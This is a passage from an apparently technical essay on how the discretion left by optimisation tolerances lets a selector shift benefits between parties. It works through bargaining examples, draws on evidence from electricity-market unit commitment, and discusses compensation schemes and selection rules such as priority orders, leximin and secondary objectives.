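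Frontiers can also curve smoothly, for example when extra hours are worth less and less to each party. Suppose that the gain from the shared machine is ten times the square root of the hours received, so that 25 hours are worth 50 and 100 hours are worth 100. A 1% tolerance on the Nash product then lets a selector raise A's gain by 6.8%, compared with the 10% that the bound permits. The square root is still there, but with a smaller multiplier. (In hours, A's share can now rise to 57, because the extra hours do less for A's gain.)

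### Different ways of stating the tolerance

Researchers measure shortfalls from the best Nash score in several ways. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) uses the plain product and measures the shortfall as an absolute difference. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) also starts from the geometric mean and describes maximising the sum of logarithms as equivalent.

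The same policy maximises all of these objectives, but they are no longer equivalent once there is a tolerance. If ten parties allow the geometric mean to fall by 1%, the product can fall to 0.99¹⁰ of its maximum, a drop of 9.6%. Solving the inequality for δ gives the following limits on how much one party's gain can rise.

| Number of parties | 1% off the product | 1% off the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
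| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 48% |
| 100 | 15% | 212% |

With 100 parties, a selector could more than triple one party's gain by taking about 2% from each of the others, and the geometric mean would still be within 1% of its maximum. By contrast, a 1% tolerance on the product limits the increase in one party's gain to just under 15%, however many parties there are.

The selector can also use the tolerance against a single party. With ten parties, a 1% tolerance on the product lets the selector cut one party's gain by about 13%, and a 1% tolerance on the geometric mean lets it cut that gain by about 37%.

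An absolute tolerance on the product is riskier still, because its effect depends on the units. In the two-party example, a shortfall of 25 is 1% of 2,500. With ten parties at 10 hours each, the product is ten billion, and a shortfall of 25 allows almost no movement. But if those ten parties measure their gains as fractions of the 100 hours, each has 0.1 and the product is one ten-billionth. Even a tolerance of 0.01 would allow every policy, including one that gives a party nothing.

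A tolerance can also apply directly to the condition on the ratios. *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022) calls an allocation α-proportionally fair if no alternative would multiply the parties' utilities by more than α on average. Ebadian and colleagues show that when the attainable set is convex and described by a manageable number of linear constraints, standard methods can find a policy with α = 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

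With α at 1.01, this test narrows A's range in the 100-hour example to between 49.5 and 50.5. A policy that gives A only 45 hours fails, because an alternative that gives A all 100 multiplies A's gain by 2.22 and B's by zero, an average of 1.11. In the data-centre example, however, the test still allows the university's gain to rise by almost 10%, about as much as a 1% tolerance on the product allows. No available alternative to that policy raises the hospital's gain enough to bring the average above 1.01.

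### Weighted sums and near ties

The equal-weight sum in the 100-hour example tied exactly, but near ties can be just as troublesome. Suppose that B's jobs waste some machine time, so each useful hour for B costs A s hours, with s greater than 1. The sum is then highest when A gets the whole machine. Each hour that the selector gives to B lowers the sum by s − 1, so B can gain at most

ε/(s − 1).

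(With weights p for A and q for B, the denominator is ps − q.)

With a tolerance of 1 hour, which is 1% of the best sum, B can get 4 hours if s is 1.25. If s is only 1.01, the formula allows 100 hours, which is more than B can use. The selector can then give the whole machine to either party, because B's 99 useful hours are within 1% of A's 100. An exact optimiser would give it all to A.

Diminishing returns make the equal-weight sum better behaved. Let κ be the rate at which the slope of the frontier changes around the optimum. Near the optimum, raising A's gain by t costs B slightly more than t, and the sum falls by about κt²/2. The largest shift is therefore

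t ≈ √(2ε/κ).

If each party's gain is ten times the square root of its hours, the optimum gives each party 50 hours, worth 70.7. The slope changes at a rate of κ ≈ 0.028, and 1% of the best sum is 1.41, so the formula gives a shift of about 10 in A's gain. An exact calculation puts A's gain between 60 and 80, or 36 to 64 hours. This range is much narrower than 0 to 100, but still much wider than the range under the Nash product.

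Roulet and d'Aspremont (2017), in *Sharpness, Restart and Acceleration*, study a general inequality that covers both patterns. If d is the distance from a solution to the nearest optimal one, then for a wide class of problems

μ·d^k ≤ shortfall,

for some positive constants μ and k. A solution within the tolerance can therefore be at most (ε/μ)^(1/k) away from an optimal one. Corners have k = 1 and give a shift proportional to ε, while ordinary curved peaks have k = 2 and give a square root. Since d measures the distance to the nearest optimum, the inequality puts no limit on movement between tied optima.

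It also has limited practical use as a guarantee, since Roulet and d'Aspremont say there is no hope of observing either constant outside special cases. Parties who want to know their exposure are better off computing their ranges directly than inferring them from the shape of the frontier.

### Max-min with three parties

Max-min gave the narrowest ranges in the two-party example, but with more parties it can let one party's utility vary widely. Suppose A can use only a small machine, available for 50 hours, while B and C share a larger one, available for 150 hours. No policy can raise the smallest gain above 50, because A cannot get more. If A gets its 50 hours, any division of the larger machine that gives B and C at least 50 hours each has the highest possible score.

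B's range is therefore 50 to 100 hours at ε = 0. A tolerance of 1% widens it to 49.5 to 100.5 hours. Nearly all the selector's discretion comes from the rule, and a better optimiser would not reduce that part.

The selector could even give all three parties 50 hours and leave the larger machine idle for the other 50. Mandal and Gan prove that a minimum-welfare objective can violate Pareto optimality in this way. Requiring Pareto optimality would put the idle hours to use but wouldn't determine how to divide them, because every full division of the larger machine is Pareto optimal.

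A common refinement maximises the smallest gain first, then the second smallest, and so on. Here it gives B and C 75 hours each, as does the Nash product. However, Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, point out that several solutions can remain after this refinement. They do not assume that the attainable set is convex, and they mainly study how to share capacity among indivisible items.

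Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, computed as the largest minimum fraction, the selector has discretion over a different party, A. B and C could each get at most 150 hours, so the best minimum fraction is one half, with 75 hours each. A then needs only half of its own maximum, so the selector can give A anything from 25 to 50 hours without changing the score. In this case, requiring Pareto optimality does fix A's share at 50 hours, since cutting it helps nobody.

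### When the parties cannot mix policies

The square-root bound relies on mixtures, so parties who rule out randomisation may lose its protection. Suppose the 100 hours come in two indivisible blocks of 55 and 45. Giving each party one block yields a product of 2,475 either way, and giving both blocks to one party yields zero. Even at ε = 0, then, A can get either 45 or 55 hours, which are the endpoints of A's range under a 1% tolerance with divisible hours.

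A range can also jump when the tolerance changes slightly. Suppose an operator has just two possible schedules. The first gives A and B 50 hours each, for a product of 2,500. The second gives A 100 hours and B 24.9, for a product of 2,490, which is 0.4% lower. At a tolerance of 0.3%, A gets 50 hours, but at 0.5% the selector can double A's hours and roughly halve B's.

This could not happen if mixtures were allowed. Tossing a coin between the two schedules would give expected gains of 75 and 37.45 and a product of about 2,809, so the even split would no longer be the optimum. Moving from the first schedule to the second also multiplies A's gain by 2 and B's by 0.498, and in a convex set these ratios could not add up to more than 2 if the first schedule were the optimum. Without convexity, there is no general limit on the size of a jump. Two isolated policies can tie exactly even if one gives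 A a hundred times as much as the other and B a hundredth as much.

Parties who rule out randomisation can still check whether the bound applies. The derivation only requires that the ratios never add up to more than n, which sometimes holds in sets that are not convex. Nicosia and colleagues prove that, in any set, a solution that satisfies this condition against every alternative is unique and maximises the Nash product. The parties can test the condition with one extra optimisation, maximising a weighted sum of their gains in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain at the Nash optimum. If the maximum is at most n, the square-root bound holds for everyone; otherwise, the parties have to compute each range separately.

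Ebadian and colleagues show that a property slightly weaker than convexity is also enough. For every mixture of two policies, some available policy must give each party at least as much as the mixture does.

All-or-nothing outcomes are the most exposed, because a party's outcome then either cannot change or can change completely. In Demeulemeester and colleagues' simulated kidney exchanges with 70 pairs, an average of 29.5 patients received a transplant in some optimal solutions but not in others. These patients' ranges already cover both outcomes at ε = 0, and a positive tolerance can add patients to this group but cannot remove any. Outcomes also varied widely in the scheduling problems, where each party wanted its job finished on time. With 25 jobs, an average of 10 to 20 had delays that differed between optimal schedules, depending on the due dates. Electricity markets have a similar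 problem because a power station is either running or switched off.

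## Measured effects in electricity markets

Grid operators in the United States decide a day ahead which power stations will run. Owners submit offers stating their costs and technical limits, and the operator looks for the schedule that meets demand at the lowest total cost. Engineers call this the unit commitment problem. It is an integer program, complicated by stations' minimum outputs, start-up costs and minimum times on or off.

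Operators must publish the schedule within hours, so they usually accept a nearly optimal one. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs) explains that the software stops at a set percentage tolerance on cost or at a time limit. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) gives a tolerance of 0.1% for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The operator is therefore a selector, and the station owners are parties whose income depends on which acceptable schedule it uses.

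The schedule affects an owner's profit by determining whether the station runs and by helping to set the price that every running station receives. To find that price, the operator normally fixes the on/off decisions and calculates the cost of meeting slightly more demand with the stations that are on. Switching one station on or off can therefore change the income of all the others. If a station runs but the price doesn't cover the costs in its offer, the operator adds a "make-whole payment" for the difference.

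The tolerance applies to the cost of producing electricity, not to what consumers pay for it. Moving a dollar from consumers to an owner doesn't change the production cost, just as moving an hour from one party to the other didn't change the equal-weight sum. A schedule with an almost minimal production cost can therefore divide the money very differently from the optimal schedule.

### From 17 generators to 276

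In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), Johnson, Oren and Svoboda compared near-optimal schedules with almost equal costs, using demand data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric and a simplified set of 17 generators. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, quote the 1997 finding that the generators' combined profits differed by up to 6% between schedules. Johnson and colleagues also warned that generator owners might misstate their costs to influence which schedule the operator found.

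At the time, operators used an older method called Lagrangian relaxation, which often left larger gaps than branch and bound does. According to *Computation of Convex Hull Prices* (2020), all the US operators had switched to integer-programming solvers by 2017. In 2008, during the switch, *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, by Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, tested whether the newer method would solve the fairness problem, using offers that owners of 276 generators had submitted to New England's grid operator.

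In a simplified version of the New England problem, the solver found five near-optimal schedules before reaching the optimum. Two generators had submitted identical offers, and the optimal schedule treated them identically, but all five earlier schedules treated them differently. The average results imply that one ran in four of these schedules and the other in one. At the market price, running meant a loss of $90.70 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Make-whole payments would cover that loss, so neither owner would have reason to care which generator ran.

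Sioshansi and colleagues then solved a fuller version that included buyers' bids and a model of the transmission network. Here the solver maximised total surplus, the value of the electricity to buyers minus the cost of generating it. It found 38 near-optimal schedules before reaching the optimum, which had a surplus of about $10.87 million. For each schedule, the researchers measured how much each generator's surplus per MWh, including make-whole payments, differed from its surplus under the optimum.

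| Schedule | Gap to the optimum | Average difference per MWh | Largest difference per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 31 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.73 |
| 34 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | less than 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Schedule 20 has less than half the gap of schedule 17, but its average difference is five times as large and its largest difference is more than 17 times as large. Schedule 17 is also much closer than schedule 34 to the optimum in what generators earn, even though it falls almost $14,000 short of the optimum and schedule 34 falls only $111 short. The average differences are small compared with the surplus of about $30 per MWh that generators earned in the simplified version, but a difference of $5.61 would matter much more to the affected generator's owner.

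None of this contradicts the rule that a smaller tolerance never widens a party's range, because each row of the table describes one schedule that the solver happened to find and not the worst that could pass. Among the solver's schedules within 0.13% of the optimum, the largest difference for any generator is $5.61. Within 0.05% it is $4.41, within 0.001% it is $0.99 and within 0.0005% it is $0.11. The worst case improves at each step. (These figures probably understate the true worst case, because the solver was looking for a higher total surplus and not for schedules that hurt anyone.)

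### Differences over a full year

Owners might not mind the differences much if they were random from day to day, because gains and losses would tend to cancel out. *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* (Sioshansi and Tignor, 2012) tested whether they do by simulating a year of the New England market, scheduling each day in turn with tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. The simulation used demand records from 2005, but it had owners' offers for only one day and reused them throughout the year, so the results illustrate the effect rather than reconstruct owners' actual income.

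The differences did not cancel out. The generator whose earnings varied most in dollars earned $7.3 million at the 1% tolerance, $13.9 million at 0.01%, $9.2 million at 0.0001% and $8.1 million under exact optimisation. Its highest and lowest annual earnings differed by $6.6 million, or 81% of its earnings under exact optimisation.

In this simulation, tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% also raised the largest gain for any generator relative to the optimum, from $0.7 million to $5.8 million. The largest loss fell from $2.1 million to $0.8 million.

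Sioshansi and Tignor attribute the persistence to the cost of starting and stopping power stations. A station that runs today is more likely to run tomorrow, so an arbitrary decision can affect several days. Eldridge and O'Neill add another reason, which they credit to the 2008 study. The algorithm is deterministic, so it is likely to produce similar transfers on days with similar conditions.

A single hour can also make a large difference. On 16 September in the simulation, one generator produced almost the same amount of electricity under the 0.01% tolerance as under the optimum, but its surplus was more than $234,000 lower. Nearly all of the loss came from one hour when the price was $60 per MWh instead of $502, because the two schedules used different stations to meet the last part of demand. That day accounted for about 56% of the generator's annual loss.

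Flexible stations had the most variable income. On a day of high demand, an operator often has to choose between running a flexible station for an hour or two and starting a slower one earlier in the day. Some flexible stations run for only a few hours a year, so one such choice can determine much of their annual income. Sioshansi and Tignor warn that this risk could discourage investment in flexible stations, although grids need more of them as wind and solar power grow.

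Prices became much steadier when customers could respond to them. With fixed demand, near-optimal schedules changed the basic hourly price of energy by up to $130 per MWh. When a 10% rise in price reduced consumption by about 1%, the largest change was $26 per MWh.

### How small changes move large sums

Eldridge and colleagues (2018) compared the cost of near-optimal schedules with what consumers would pay for the electricity. They used a test case with 1,011 generators based on PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, and collected 100 schedules with costs within 0.1% of the optimal cost. The schedules' costs differed by at most about $28,000, out of a total of $29.5 million. Consumers' energy payments, however, ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a difference of $7.7 million, or about 270 times the largest difference in cost.

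Most of the money moved because the price changed. In one schedule, which cost $1,469 more than the optimum, nine generators ran at different times than in the optimal schedule. The study reports profit changes for five of them, ranging from −$496 to +$786. But the price in one evening hour rose from $59.42 to $62.58 per MWh. Consumers in the test case used about 76,000 MWh in an average hour, so a rise of that size would transfer roughly $240,000 from them to generators.

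Generator owners can gain or lose even when the price stays the same. Eldridge and colleagues show this with a small market of 15 generators, five of each type, and demand of just over 225 MWh.

| Type | Possible output | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 or 25 MWh | $15 |
| Cheap | 0 to 25 MWh | $10 |
| Expensive | 0 to 25 MWh | $25 |

The cheapest schedule costs $2,750 and uses all five cheap generators, four of the five block generators and a tiny amount of power from an expensive generator. The operator can leave out any one of the block generators, so there are five optimal schedules.

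Under standard pricing, the expensive generator sets the price at $25, because the operator would use it to meet any further demand. Each block generator that runs makes a profit of $250, and the one left out makes nothing. If the operator switches to another optimal schedule, one owner loses $250 and another gains $250, while total cost and the price stay the same. No tolerance could prevent this, because all five schedules have a gap of zero.

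### Prices that do not depend on the schedule

The remedy that Eldridge and colleagues studied leaves the operator free to choose any acceptable schedule but calculates the price separately. For the price calculation only, each on/off variable can take any value between 0 and 1, as if a station could be partly on. The price then depends on the owners' offers and demand, but not on which schedule the operator found.

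In the small market, the operator could then meet extra demand by switching on a fraction of the fifth block generator, so the price is $15. Block generators make no profit at that price whether they run or not, so their owners have no reason to care which one the operator leaves out.

This also cuts consumers' payments from $5,625 to about $3,375 and each cheap generator's profit from $375 to $125. Choosing a pricing rule therefore distributes money, much as choosing a bargaining rule does. The effect on the total bill was small in the larger 2018 test case. Consumers paid $53.7 million under the relaxed price, whichever of the 100 schedules was used, compared with an average of $53.0 million under standard pricing.

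In the later study, Eldridge and colleagues measured the total redistribution caused by near-optimal schedules. They added up the absolute changes in each generator's profit and in consumer surplus, relative to the best schedule they knew of. This measure counts a dollar twice when it moves from one party to another, so the switch between two block generators counts as $500.

The tests covered 12 cases on a standard system with 96 generators and four cases on PJM data with about 1,000 generators each. While running, the solver found 164 schedules within 0.1% of the optimum for the smaller system and 71 for PJM. The table gives the average redistribution as a percentage of production cost.

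| How the operator calculates the price | 96 generators | PJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: on/off decisions fixed | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Only scheduled stations can be partly on | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Any station can be partly on, loose constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Any station can be partly on, tight constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |

With tight constraints, the redistribution was about 80 times smaller than under standard pricing in both sets of cases. The absolute percentages are less reliable because they depend on which near-optimal schedules the solver finds. Eldridge and O'Neill used a somewhat different measure on the first 50 schedules for a PJM-based case and found average transfers of 4.5% of system cost under standard pricing and 0.19% under the relaxation.

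Under a partial version of the remedy, only the stations in the chosen schedule can be partly on, so the price still depends on the schedule. This version increased the average redistribution in the 96-generator cases, and Eldridge and O'Neill found one schedule under which it transferred an amount equal to 118% of the system cost. According to Eldridge and colleagues, MISO's pricing resembles the partial version because it lets unscheduled stations influence the price only in narrow circumstances.

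### The bound on redistribution

Eldridge and colleagues also proved a limit on the redistribution when the price is the same for every schedule. Here z is the cost of the chosen schedule, z* is the lowest possible cost and λ is the price.

At that price, there is a maximum profit each generator can earn within its own technical limits. L(λ) is what consumers would pay for their electricity at price λ minus the sum of these maximum profits, and it is a lower bound on the cost of any schedule. In the small market at $25, consumers pay $5,625 and the generators could earn at most $3,125, so L(λ) is $2,500, which is $250 below the true minimum cost.

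The theorem states that

redistribution ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L(λ)).

The proof uses each generator's lost opportunity cost, which is its maximum profit at price λ minus the profit from the schedule it received. When supply exactly meets demand, the lost opportunity costs of all generators add up to z − L(λ).

If the operator paid every generator its full lost opportunity cost, each would earn its maximum profit under any schedule. The only effect of choosing one schedule over another would be that consumers pay the extra production cost, z − z*.

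In practice, operators pay only part of the lost opportunity cost, so a generator's profit can fall below its maximum by up to that cost. Between the chosen schedule and the optimal one, its profit can change by at most the sum of its lost opportunity costs under the two. Adding these limits for all the generators gives

(z − L(λ)) + (z* − L(λ)).

Consumers' total payments change only because the side payments change, so the same expression bounds the effect on consumers. Doubling this bound to cover both groups and rearranging gives the theorem.

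The first part of the bound measures how far the schedule is from the optimum, and more computing can reduce it. The second part is a duality gap at the market price. It remains even if the operator finds the exact optimum, because a single price fits poorly with stations that can only be on or off. In the small market at $25, the first part is zero and the second is 4 × $250 = $1,000, while the actual redistribution is $500. At $15, both parts are essentially zero.

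The second part also explains why tight constraints worked better than loose ones. In the 96-generator cases, the relaxed problem with tight constraints cost on average only 0.28% less than the actual schedule, while with loose constraints it cost about 30% less. An operator who doesn't know the true optimum can compute a slightly weaker version of the bound from the certificate's lower bound on cost and the cost of the relaxed problem. With tight constraints, the actual redistribution never exceeded about a tenth of this weaker bound.

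The theorem does not generally cover standard pricing, because the price usually changes with the schedule. Eldridge and colleagues could not find a comparable limit for standard pricing that an operator could calculate without first solving the problem exactly.

### When owners act to avoid being left out

Payments that depend on an arbitrary choice give owners a reason to interfere with it. US markets let an owner commit a generator in advance, so that it runs regardless of what the optimisation would have chosen. In the small market at $25, if no owner commits in advance, a block generator has a four-in-five chance of running and an expected profit of $200. If only one owner does, that owner is certain of a $250 profit.

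But if all five owners commit their own generators, the operator has to run every block generator and reduce the output of the cheap ones. The price falls to $10, and each block generator loses $125. Eldridge and colleagues calculated the equilibrium in which every owner commits with the same probability, which is 83%. Each owner's expected profit is then only about $72, much less than if they had all left the choice to the operator.

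About 40% of the time, all five commit, which raises the cost of production from $2,750 to $2,875. Eldridge and colleagues give the expected increase as 1.4%, but the probabilities and costs in their 2018 appendix imply about 1.8%. Both figures are many times larger than the 0.1% tolerance. The increase disappears at a price of $15, where an owner gains nothing by committing.

We know less about how much of this happens in real markets. In 2018, Eldridge and colleagues reported that stations committed or scheduled by their owners made up 78% of the committed resources in MISO. Many of these owners may have done this simply because the operator's software modelled their stations badly. The calculation for the small market shows that strategic commitment can be profitable, but nobody has used it to estimate the cost in a real market.

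A more radical response is to let owners, rather than the operator, schedule their stations. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011) conclude that this can overcome some of the fairness and incentive problems but wastes resources because nobody coordinates the stations across time and place. The parties to a shared AI policy could not easily do the same, because a single policy has to be chosen for all of them.

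### Compensation for an AI policy

The electricity studies measure what happens when a selector chooses arbitrarily. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), which examines generators' revenues under several pricing schemes, describes the operator's choice among near-optimal schedules as random. None of these studies shows an operator favouring a particular owner. The researchers mostly took whatever schedules the solver found, so a selector who searched for one owner's best schedule could find one at least as good for that owner as those in the studies, and probably better.

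Other features of electricity markets make the sums larger than they would be for a typical AI policy. Most of the money moved because one price applied to every station, and tenants who share a data centre under a bargained policy may have no such price. The operators also minimise total cost, regardless of how the parties share the benefits. If they maximised a Nash product instead, the square-root bound would limit the transfers when the attainable set is convex. The percentages from PJM and New England are therefore poor estimates for AI policies, although a smaller gap could still leave a given party worse off.

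Eldridge and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had argued in legal proceedings that an operator's choice of schedule was arbitrary. They could not tell whether such claims would be weak or whether generator owners didn't know what they would have earned under the optimal schedule, so the lack of claims is not good evidence that the choice is harmless. Parties to an AI policy would also have difficulty knowing how they would have fared under the optimal policy if they saw only the chosen policy and its certificate.

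Parties who can pay each other could use a version of the electricity remedy. In the example of the two indivisible blocks of 55 and 45 hours, where each party gets one block, the Nash product is the same whichever party gets the larger one. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to both A and B, and they agree in advance that whoever gets the larger block pays the other $50. Each party then ends up with a benefit worth $500 however the selector assigns the blocks, so the selector cannot favour either of them.

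The parties don't need to value the hours equally. If an hour is worth $10 to A and $6 to B, a $40 payment leaves A with $510 if it gets the larger block and $490 if it gets the smaller one. B ends up with $290 for the larger block and $310 for the smaller one. Both now prefer A to get the larger block, so the selector cannot help one by hurting the other.

With more complicated policies, the parties could agree on a target for each party before the optimiser runs, and compensate anyone who falls short. Someone would have to cover any overall loss from using a near-optimal policy, as consumers do when operators pay full lost opportunity costs. Parties might also exaggerate their losses to collect more. Eldridge and colleagues cite JP Morgan's conduct in the Californian electricity market, which led to a $410 million settlement, as an example of how side payments can encourage distorted offers.

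The larger obstacle is that compensation works only for losses that money can make up for. Tenants who rent computing time can probably agree on an hourly price. But a hospital may be unable to accept cash for a delay that harms patients, and people who disagree about acceptable risks from an AI system may refuse to put a price on them. In those cases the parties have to restrict how the selector chooses the policy.

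## Fixed selection rules and the parties' incentives to game them

Before the optimiser runs, the parties can restrict the selector by agreeing on a selection rule, which is a procedure that picks one policy from the acceptable set. If the rule returns the same policy whoever runs it, the choice is canonical, and the selector has nothing left to decide.

In the 100-hour example, a 1% tolerance on the Nash product lets A receive anywhere from 45 to 55 hours, and different rules pick different points in that range. A fair rule should give the same result if the parties swap names, one party reports its utility in different units, or one party registers as two, since none of these changes affects what the parties need.

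A party can gain from registering twice under the bargaining rule itself. Three equal parties would each get a third of the machine, so A could raise its share to two thirds by splitting in two. Suppose the parties prevent this by giving each of A's halves half of B's weight. The score is then B's hours multiplied by the square root of the product of the two halves' hours. A's halves can still receive between 45 and 55 hours in total, so any further advantage from splitting comes from the selection rule.

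### Priority orders

A priority order ranks the parties and serves them in turn. If S₀ is the acceptable set, then

Sₖ = the policies in Sₖ₋₁ that give party k its highest utility.

After the last party's turn, each party gets the same utility from all the remaining policies, so it doesn't matter which one the selector picks. If A comes first, A gets 55 hours and B gets 45. Changing units makes no difference, because it doesn't change which policy a party likes best, but swapping the parties' names swaps their hours. The parties could take turns at the top of the list, but a party that registered as two would then come first in two months out of three instead of one month out of two.

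Demeulemeester and colleagues give two ways to compute this choice when each party is either selected or not. They draw the order at random, but both methods also work for a fixed order. Their first method adds a small bonus to the score for each selected party: 1/2 for the first in the order, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. If scores are whole numbers, the bonuses can't make a lower-scoring selection win, because they add up to less than 1. Each bonus is also larger than all the later ones combined, so selecting a party takes priority over selecting any number of parties after it. A solver with a precision of 0.00001 can handle about 16 parties at a time with this method.

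The bonuses only break exact ties. With a positive tolerance, the first party may be entitled to a policy that scores one unit less, but a solver that maximises the adjusted score will never choose that policy. The second method handles this case. It requires the solver to select the first party, checks whether any solution within the tolerance remains, keeps the requirement if one does, and moves on to the next party. This requires solving at most one extra integer program per party.

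No deterministic rule can ignore names in every problem. If two otherwise identical parties want one indivisible place, the rule has to give it to one of them. Either swapping their names changes who gets it, or the rule uses something else to tell them apart.

### A second objective

The parties may prefer to use the remaining freedom for something useful, such as saving energy. If an hour of A's jobs uses a kilowatt-hours and an hour of B's uses b, then giving A x hours uses

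a·x + b·(100 − x).

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point in the band is always at an end. A gets 55 hours if its jobs are cheaper and 45 if B's are. If the two cost the same, every split ties and the rule can't select one.

Even a small difference in energy use is enough to shift hours under the rule. Suppose A's jobs use 0.99 kilowatt-hours per hour and B's use 1. An even split uses 99.5 kilowatt-hours, and giving A 55 hours uses 99.45. The rule moves five hours from B to A to save 0.05% of the energy every time the parties renew the policy.

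Yet "use the least energy" passes all three tests. It ignores names and units, and A's jobs use the same energy whether A registers once or twice. The tests can catch some unfair rules but cannot show that a rule is even-handed. If B's jobs needed less memory, "use the least memory" would give B the 55 hours and sound just as neutral. Someone who wants the rule to favour one party can look for a respectable objective that does so.

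### Leximin

Leximin refines max-min by going on to maximise the second-smallest gain, then the third-smallest, and so on. In the 100-hour example, it picks 50 hours for each party from the acceptable set. The resulting gains are unique on a convex set because, as Demeulemeester and colleagues point out, the average of two leximin solutions with different gains would be better than both.

Leximin favours the party with the smallest number, which may only reflect the units. In the data-centre example, the Nash optimum gives the hospital 6 and the university 2. Leximin uses the whole tolerance of 0.25 to raise the university's gain, selecting 5.13 for the hospital and 2.29 for the university. If the university multiplies its utilities by ten, and the parties convert the tolerance to match, the hospital has the smaller number. Leximin then selects the other end of the acceptable range, where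 the hospital gains 6.06 and the university gains 1.94 in the old units.

Measuring each party's position within its own range removes this problem. The rule then compares

(utility − lowest acceptable utility) / (highest acceptable utility − lowest acceptable utility).

In the data centre, this puts both tenants 53% of the way up their ranges, whatever units they use, with gains of 5.63 and 2.12. The university still does better than at the Nash optimum, because most of the acceptable policies lie on its side of that optimum.

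Splitting a party also affects leximin. If A registers as two parties, each half gets at most 27.5 hours even at the top of A's band, which is less than B's 45. Leximin therefore gives A's halves all 55 hours. If leximin compares positions within ranges instead of hours, splitting raises A's total only from 50 to about 50.1.

### Norms, entropy and centres

Some rules choose the policy that spreads machine time most evenly across job types. If fᵢ is the share of time that goes to job type i, the smallest-norm rule minimises the sum of fᵢ², and the largest-entropy rule maximises the sum of −fᵢ log fᵢ. The first sum is strictly convex and the second is strictly concave, so on a convex set each rule selects exactly one combination of shares. With one job type per party and no idle time, both rules give A and B 50 hours each.

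Both formulas are sensitive to how the developer lists the jobs. If the developer divides A's jobs into training and testing but leaves B's as a single type, both formulas would give each type a third of the machine if they could, but the tolerance limits A to 55 hours. This happens without A registering twice or changing anything it does.

Applying the smallest-norm rule to the parties' gains has a different drawback. The rule favors smaller gains because they have a smaller norm, so it gives each party 49.75 hours and leaves the machine idle for half an hour.

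A central policy can waste time too. If the rule takes the average of all the acceptable combinations of gains, each party gets only about 49.9 hours, because the acceptable set includes policies that leave the machine idle for a short time. The parties could fix this by handing out the idle time afterwards. The average is unique and doesn't depend on units, but it is hard to compute exactly with many parties. People usually estimate it from random samples instead, which means someone has to choose the random seed.

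| Rule | A's hours | Ignores names? | Ignores units? | If A registers as two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, A first | 55 | No | Yes | Depends on the new order |
| Least energy, A's jobs cheaper | 55 | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Leximin on gains | 50 | Yes | No | A gets 55 |
| Leximin on positions within ranges | 50 | Yes | Yes | A gets 50.1 |
| Smallest norm or largest entropy of time shares | 50 | Yes | Yes | A gets 55 |
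| Average of the acceptable set | 49.9 | Yes | Yes | Almost no change |

### The second problem has a tolerance too

Most of these rules require solving another optimisation problem, and the solver will normally stop within some tolerance of that optimum too. The selector can then choose among the near-optimal answers to the second problem. A third objective could narrow them down, but it would need its own tolerance, and so on. *Reproducibility in Optimization* (2022) studies the closely related question of how much results can differ when someone reruns the same code on the same data. *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) reports that an algorithm with only inexact information about the slope of the objective can reach only a neighbourhood of the optimum.

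The selector can also influence the outcome through the published upper bound, because fewer policies pass when the bound is loose. In the 100-hour example, A can have up to 55 hours if the selector proves the exact bound of 2,500, but only 53 with a bound of 2,516 and 50 with a bound of 2,525. Even a selector who follows a rule that puts A first can therefore give A anything from 50 to 55 hours by deciding how much effort to put into tightening the bound. Leximin would give A 50 hours with any of these bounds.

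The parties can prevent this by fixing the bound in advance. They could let anyone submit a proven bound until a deadline, then use the lowest one to define the acceptable set. The selector then can't change the set after seeing what the rule would choose.

A strongly convex second objective deals with most of the remaining discretion. An objective f is strongly convex with constant m if its value rises at least as fast as a parabola around its lowest point. For every policy y in a convex acceptable set and the best policy y*,

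f(y) ≥ f(y*) + (m/2)·(distance from y to y*)².

If the solver gets within η of the lowest value, its policy is therefore at most √(2η/m) away from the best one.

Take the equal-weight sum, under which every split of the 100 hours ties and a smaller ε is no help. Suppose the second objective is to minimise the sum of the squares of the parties' hours. If A gets 50 + d hours, that sum is

(50 + d)² + (50 − d)² = 5,000 + 2d².

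A solver that gets within 0.02 of the minimum must give A between 49.9 and 50.1 hours, so A's range shrinks from 100 hours to 0.2. Choosing within that range probably doesn't require a third objective. Narrowing it further is as hard as under the Nash product, because the range again shrinks only with the square root of the tolerance.

The energy objective constrains the selector much less. A's jobs and B's differ by only 0.01 kilowatt-hours per hour, so with a 0.1% tolerance on energy use, the selector could follow the rule and still choose almost any split from 45 to 55.

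These guarantees rely on a convex set. If the parties rule out randomisation, the second problem is another integer program and may be as hard as the first. Two policies can then have almost the same value under the second objective and still treat the parties very differently. The selector could publish a list of candidate policies and apply the rule exactly to that list, but it would still choose which policies to include.

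### Proving that a policy is the canonical one

An ordinary certificate proves that a policy is within the optimality tolerance, but to enforce a selection rule, the parties need proof that the policy is the one the rule requires.

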